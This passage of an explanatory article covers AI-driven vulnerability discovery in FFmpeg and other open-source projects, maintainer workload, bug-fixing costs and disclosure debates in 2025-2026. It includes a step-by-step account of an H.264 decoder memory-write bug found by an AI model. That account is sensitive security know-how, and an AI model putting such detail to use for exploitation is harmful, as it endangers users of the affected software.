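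In the later Hacker News discussion, Kastagg suggested more charitably that a maintainer may snap at the hundredth report because of the ninety-nine before it. That may explain the word, but it doesn't make it accurate. As esrauch observed, nobody in the discussion produced one of the bad reports, and everyone kept returning to a single valid one.

Maintainers still have to fix the bug after receiving a perfect report, which is why FFmpeg asked for patches. Tonetegeatinst, who had followed vulnerability reports for more than eight years, thought it common courtesy to propose one. But Derf_, who had received many patches from security researchers while maintaining multimedia libraries, wrote that somebody who knows the code must still review them and often rewrite them. The reviewer has to check whether the patch fixes the cause or only hides the symptom, and whether the same mistake occurs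 elsewhere. Lauss improved on one of Niedermayer's SANM patches, even though Niedermayer had worked on FFmpeg for more than twenty years.

Shishkov doubted that newcomers who sent patches to FFmpeg would get any feedback, or that anyone would help them bring a rough patch up to the project's standard. Perhaps, he wrote, they should submit their "own reviewers" too. A company with Google's staff could more or less do that by lending FFmpeg an engineer who learns the code. By the time of the podcast, Kunhya and Kempf said, Google had started sending patches and offering rewards for fixes.

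Donations also rose substantially, according to Kunhya, but not enough to employ one full-time developer. FFmpeg had announced a $100,000 donation on 29 October, so that donation did not result from the quarrel with Google.

### Did security reports drive developers away?

On 16 October FFmpeg claimed that "arguably the most brilliant engineer" in the project had left because of security demands. It said he had reverse-engineered dozens of formats by hand, which means working out how a format functions from the software that plays it. Shishkov tried to identify the man. He counted about 450 decoders, of which fewer than 200 might be based on reverse engineering, and could name only four people who had worked out more than ten formats. Two of them, Niedermayer and Peter Ross, were still active. The third, Fabrice Bellard, had drifted away in the mid-2000s because of other interests. The fourth,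 Paul B Mahol, told Shishkov that he left because other developers obstructed his work on video filters, and that the post was not about him.

Shishkov concluded that FFmpeg had bent or invented the story. He did not include himself among the four, although he had also reverse-engineered formats and written decoders for them. His own farewell is the nearest match to the story. In *How Projects Wither and Die* (Shishkov, 2014), he announced that he was giving up after nine and a half years because security holes had killed the fun. Fuzzers could produce millions of damaged files, he wrote, "yet there are no tools for generating correct patches". He compared the result to an unpaid maintenance contract, with somebody asking every week whether he had fixed it yet.

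Shishkov's departure only partly matches FFmpeg's claim. He was leaving Libav, and had left FFmpeg in 2011, before security reports became such a nuisance. He later gave other reasons for leaving both, including feeling that he was working for free for somebody else's benefit. Luca Barbato, another Libav developer, felt differently about the work, commenting that he enjoyed fixing security bugs but could not always make time for it without pay. FFmpeg's specific claim remains unsupported, but the grievance behind it is real and predates Big Sleep by more than a decade.

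Reporters' usual example in 2025 was Nick Wellnhofer, who had maintained libxml2, which all the major browsers use, and its companion libxslt. Both libraries handle XML, a common format for structured data. Wellnhofer had been unhappy for several years. Wellnhofer (2022), in *Release of libxml2 2.9.13*, called the CVE system "severely flawed" for open-source projects because anyone could request a CVE number for a project's bug without coordinating with its maintainers.

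News sites gave different versions of his departure. PiunikaWeb reported that he had stepped down from libxslt, while Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* (2025) reported that he was resigning from libxml2 and stopping work in December. These were probably two steps in one withdrawal. PiunikaWeb also attributes to him a remark about enjoying reverse engineering, which sounds much more like a codec developer than the maintainer of an XML library.

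His own complaints in 2025 were about unpaid time. He spent hours triaging other people's security reports, and he objected to Google's Project Zero, "the best white-hat security researchers money can buy", putting pressure on volunteers. (White-hat researchers look for flaws in order to get them fixed.) The security company Positive Technologies also pressed the project, saying it would publish its research after 90 days and asking which version would contain the fix. These complaints concern human researchers, so they are evidence about unpaid security work in general but little evidence about AI.

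Wellnhofer responded by no longer honouring deadlines and secrecy periods. He would treat security bugs like any others, making them public as soon as they were reported and leaving them until a maintainer had time to fix them. This frees volunteers from deadlines set by others, but attackers learn of each bug when everyone else does.

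## More AI-found bugs, and more patches, in 2026

In 2026, other companies also used AI to look for bugs in FFmpeg's code, and some sent patches. Google's conduct changed much less, as far as outsiders can tell.

### Google after the quarrel

Neither Google nor FFmpeg seems to have announced any Google funding for the project since the dispute. The best evidence that Google responded to the demand for patches is still Kunhya and Kempf's remark on the podcast, but it doesn't show whether Big Sleep's reports now routinely include a patch.

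Google's 90-day deadline and one-week notice remain in force. When Google Project Zero updated its public list of reports on 3 November 2026, it still called the notice a trial, 15 months after the trial began. The list for 2026 contains no FFmpeg bugs, but it may not cover everything Big Sleep finds, so this is only weak evidence that Google stopped reporting bugs to the project. Google's conventional fuzzing certainly continued. *Commit graph* shows that in May 2026 Niedermayer was still fixing bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found, including a division by zero in the OpenEXR decoder.

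Six reports on Project Zero's list had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel software. Some open-source projects were much quicker. Developers of FreeType, a free library for drawing fonts, fixed four bugs within four days of each report, and the Linux kernel's developers took 7 to 31 days. These figures don't show how many hours the repairs took or whether anybody was paid for them.

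### Anthropic's patches

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how they used it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The model first ranked a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies then each took a file, read the code and ran the program to test for suspected bugs. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth pursuing. For FFmpeg this took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

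The best-known result was a bug in the decoder for H.264, one of the most popular video formats:

1. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table recording which slice each block belongs to.
2. An entry in the table can't exceed 65,535, but the counter that numbers the slices can go much higher.
3. FFmpeg first fills the whole table with 65,535, meaning that no slice owns the position yet.
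4. An attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices. Counting from zero, the last one is number 65,535.
5. While decoding that slice, FFmpeg checks whether a neighbouring block belongs to it. An empty position now gives the answer yes, so the decoder treats a block that doesn't exist as real and writes outside its memory.

Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame and never triggers the bug. The choice of marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the bug critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit. The bug's age got more attention than its severity. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that age is a poor measure of a bug's quality, since an old bug may be unreachable or already known to people who kept quiet about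 it.

FFmpeg was pleased with Anthropic's patches. According to PiunikaWeb, FFmpeg's X account complained that companies often talk about helping open source without sending code, but said of Anthropic that "there are real patches they sent". When somebody asked why FFmpeg wasn't angry about sloppy AI contributions, it replied, "Because the patches appear to be written by humans." PiunikaWeb credited the fixes to Mythos, so their authorship is unclear. Either way, FFmpeg welcomed AI-found bugs when they came with working patches, which fits what it had asked of Google.

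Anthropic also hired security contractors to validate reports by hand before sending them. In one case, described in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J*, the security firm Ada Logics confirmed an FFmpeg bug, rated its severity high and handled the disclosure. The fix changed a single line, rearranging a sum that checks whether enough data is left to read.

By the time of the announcement, FFmpeg 8.1 had fixed three of the other bugs Mythos found, and many more were going through private disclosure. Carlini and colleagues said that human checking kept them from flooding maintainers. It also slowed the process. Across all the projects they had examined, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities.

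### Twenty-one bugs for $1,000

The security startup depthfirst then ran its own AI agent on FFmpeg, using existing models. According to depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, the agent found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities for about $1,000, after Google had disclosed 13 found by Big Sleep and Anthropic had searched the code itself. It looked for places where an attacker's data enters the program, followed the data through the code and built a file to prove each bug. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site and not the forum of the same name, reported that one of the bugs dated from 2003.

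Depthfirst sells this kind of search, so it has an interest in reporting a low price and a high bug count. But FFmpeg's code history supports at least some of the finds. *Commit graph* contains fixes from early May that credit Zhenpeng (Leo) Lin of depthfirst with finding the bugs and carry Niedermayer's sign-off, which means he vouched for the changes. He probably wrote them as well. Somebody also had to copy these fixes from the main code to an older release series.

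The company also contributed at least one fix. Another researcher, Seung Min Shin, had reported that FFmpeg's code for RTSP, a protocol for controlling video streams, accepted a negative number as the length of a message. A depthfirst bot wrote the patch, which rejects any length that isn't positive, and Niedermayer signed off on that too.

Some patches don't save the maintainers any work. In January 2026 FFmpeg praised a bug finder from the group PWNO, which said it had found and patched six memory bugs in two days. But a commenter on Hacker News wrote that FFmpeg had rejected the group's patch as too large and that a maintainer had written the fix himself.

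By late November, Debian listed more than 140 FFmpeg CVEs with 2026 numbers, compared with the seven from Google's reports in the summer of 2025. Nearly all the 2026 numbers fall into two unbroken runs, which suggests that somebody requested them in bulk. The descriptions indicate that FFmpeg 9.1 fixed more than 40, but most were still open in Debian's packages. Debian's list includes memory leaks and divisions by zero as well as more dangerous errors. It doesn't record who found them or whether AI was involved.

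### What a $48 bug costs to fix

The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* specifies that the money was spent on computing, which works out to about $48 per bug. The figure therefore excludes the salaries of the people who built the agent and the cost of everything that happened after FFmpeg received the reports.

Pesoli and colleagues split the total cost of a bug-hunting campaign into five parts:

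- C_G, generating candidate reports, including the runs that find nothing;
- C_V, validating them, which means reproducing each bug and removing duplicates;
- C_I, working out the impact, such as whether an attacker could exploit the bug;
- C_R, preparing the repair, with a patch, tests and an explanation;
- C_T, deciding what to fix first, handling disclosure, reviewing the patch and shipping it.

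The total is C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T. Depthfirst's $48 covers C_G and the automated part of C_V. Maintainers bear most of C_T whatever the finder does, and they also bear C_R if no usable patch arrives.

Nobody has published the hours that FFmpeg spent on these 21 bugs, so any estimate needs an assumption. The table below values an hour at $150, which is within the $100 to $250 range that Pesoli and colleagues use for expert checking and close to the €141 an hour implied by FFmpeg's 2025 application for German funding.

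| Assumed maintainer time per bug | Cost per bug | Time for all 21 bugs | Cost compared with $48 of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $50 | 7 hours | about the same |
| 1 hour | $150 | 21 hours | 3 times |
| 3 hours | $450 | 63 hours | 9 times |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | 168 hours | 25 times |

Maintainers' time therefore becomes the larger cost once a bug takes more than about 20 minutes. Three hours per bug is a plausible middle figure, since the SANM bug took two people an evening. At that rate, the 21 bugs would take about a seventh of the 460 hours that Niedermayer had proposed to spend on security work over nine months, and 140 bugs would take nearly all of them, although many small bugs would take less time.

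A patch from the finder saves the maintainers some of this work, but not all of it. If writing the fix takes half of the three hours, and checking the bug, reviewing the change and releasing it take the rest, a good patch cuts the cost of the maintainers' time from $450 to $225. That is still almost five times the computing cost.

These sums show that finding bugs has become cheap compared with fixing them. AI may not be responsible for the whole cost of the fixes, because the bugs were already in the code and somebody might have had to fix them eventually. But it does make the work arrive sooner and in large batches.

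### Real bugs and false reports

Much of the public argument about AI reports concerns invented bugs, which were not FFmpeg's problem with Google. Even when every reported bug is real, the recipient can be left with a lot of work sorting out which ones are vulnerabilities. In an earlier project, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about its Firefox browser. Carlini and colleagues say that every one described a real bug, while Pesoli and colleagues point out that Mozilla accepted only 22 as vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true, since a program can misbehave in ways that are no use to an attacker.

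QEMU, a free program that emulates whole computers, also saw a sharp rise in bug reports, which the QEMU developer Alex Bennée dates to about March 2026 in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026). One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within minutes. Bad reports became harder to recognise as the writing improved. One report of nearly 4,000 words turned out to describe a program stopping when it received corrupted data. Even after reading it, Bennée could not say whether the bug was critical and thought a specialist would have to decide.

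Around two thirds of QEMU's code has maintainers able to review changes, many of them paid. Nearly half of its open confidential issues are in the neglected third, where Bennée thinks nobody is likely to look at them. Like QEMU, FFmpeg has decades of C code and many little-used corners, but fewer people are paid to maintain it. The comparison makes FFmpeg's complaint more believable, though it doesn't measure FFmpeg's own workload. Like FFmpeg, Bennée asks reporters who automate their bug-hunting to propose a patch, partly because a patch is often easier to understand than the report.

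The broadest evidence comes from *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 120,918 bug reports to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The projects were the Linux kernel and 100 popular projects chosen at random from 376 on GitHub that met the study's criteria. Two language models labelled the reports independently, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements. The labels distinguish bugs that AI discovered from bugs that people ran into and then used AI to diagnose or write up.

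AI played a part in 0.7% of reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Reports of bugs discovered by AI were less common than reports involving AI in any way, but their number grew faster, from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026. Maintainers gave no clear verdict on 62% of the AI-discovered reports. They did not reject AI-discovered reports significantly more often than other reports.

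Liu and colleagues also counted maintainers' visible actions on each report, such as asking questions, testing the bug or suggesting a fix. AI-discovered reports received 0.93 fewer actions on average than other reports to the same project in the same quarter, and fewer than a fifth of them got a reply. AI-assisted reports of human-discovered bugs received 0.46 more actions.

This counts against the simplest version of the claim that AI-found bugs shift work onto maintainers, in which every such bug creates extra work, because maintainers often leave reports unanswered. However, the study can't measure time spent reading a report without answering it, and it covers public issues rather than private security reports with deadlines. FFmpeg is probably not in the sample, because it handles its bug reports outside GitHub. A project facing a publication date and a CVE number may find it harder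 to ignore a report than most projects in the study.

The study also supports the warning that patches need review. Maintainers used 14 of the 83 explicitly AI-generated fixes, a smaller share than of other fixes proposed in the same period. They rejected 8 of 34 AI-generated test cases, or 24%, compared with 5% of the others. Careful preparation seems to help. Liu and colleagues reran each test on the latest code and had colleagues review it before reporting 53 AI-discovered bugs of their own, and maintainers confirmed 37.

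### Does 90 days of secrecy still work?

The volume of reports has also weakened the case for keeping each bug secret until it has a fix. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, raised this in April 2026 in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source vulnerabilities. He was tempted to assume that anything one person finds with a language model, others can easily find too. If so, secrecy would keep the information from people who could help but not from attackers.

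In a follow-up the next day, Stanley said the projects already limited secrecy to 90 days, but handling so many reports in private was causing accidental leaks. Developers were pasting secret bugs into public AI services to get help with the fixes. Stanley argued that publishing a report immediately would let a whole community work on it, not just a few exhausted coordinators.

Colleagues gave Stanley several reasons to keep the existing system. Some AI companies promise business customers not to train models on their data. New information took about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the secrecy lasts. Searching with AI also takes time and money, so it is an exaggeration to say that anyone can repeat a discovery. Stanley decided to keep using secrecy, but only where necessary.

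FFmpeg's experience offers some support to both sides. Depthfirst's 21 new finds show that three AI searches of the same code did not all find the same bugs, so someone else won't necessarily find a bug that is kept secret. But at $1,000 a search, many people can afford to try. Lucas Holt, whom Stanley quotes, asked anyone who does publish immediately to have their AI write a possible patch as well.

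Google has received a surge of AI-generated bug reports too. According to The Hacker News, it overhauled its own bug bounty, the programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, in April 2026 after the surge. It now prefers a short test that reproduces the bug to a long explanation. Liu and colleagues add that Google has suspended some of its channels for submitting vulnerabilities. Even Google, then, limits how many reports it will accept from others, though this doesn't make Big Sleep's reports to FFmpeg any less accurate.

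Companies with enough engineers can handle a large increase in bug reports. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the mostly large American firms that had early access to Mythos with Chinese technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, although the number exploited did not change. Anthropic chose which firms got early access, and the Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, so access may not explain the whole difference.

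Mosk's results support Google's argument that finding bugs early protects users, but they come almost entirely from companies that can pay people to fix the bugs. Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.
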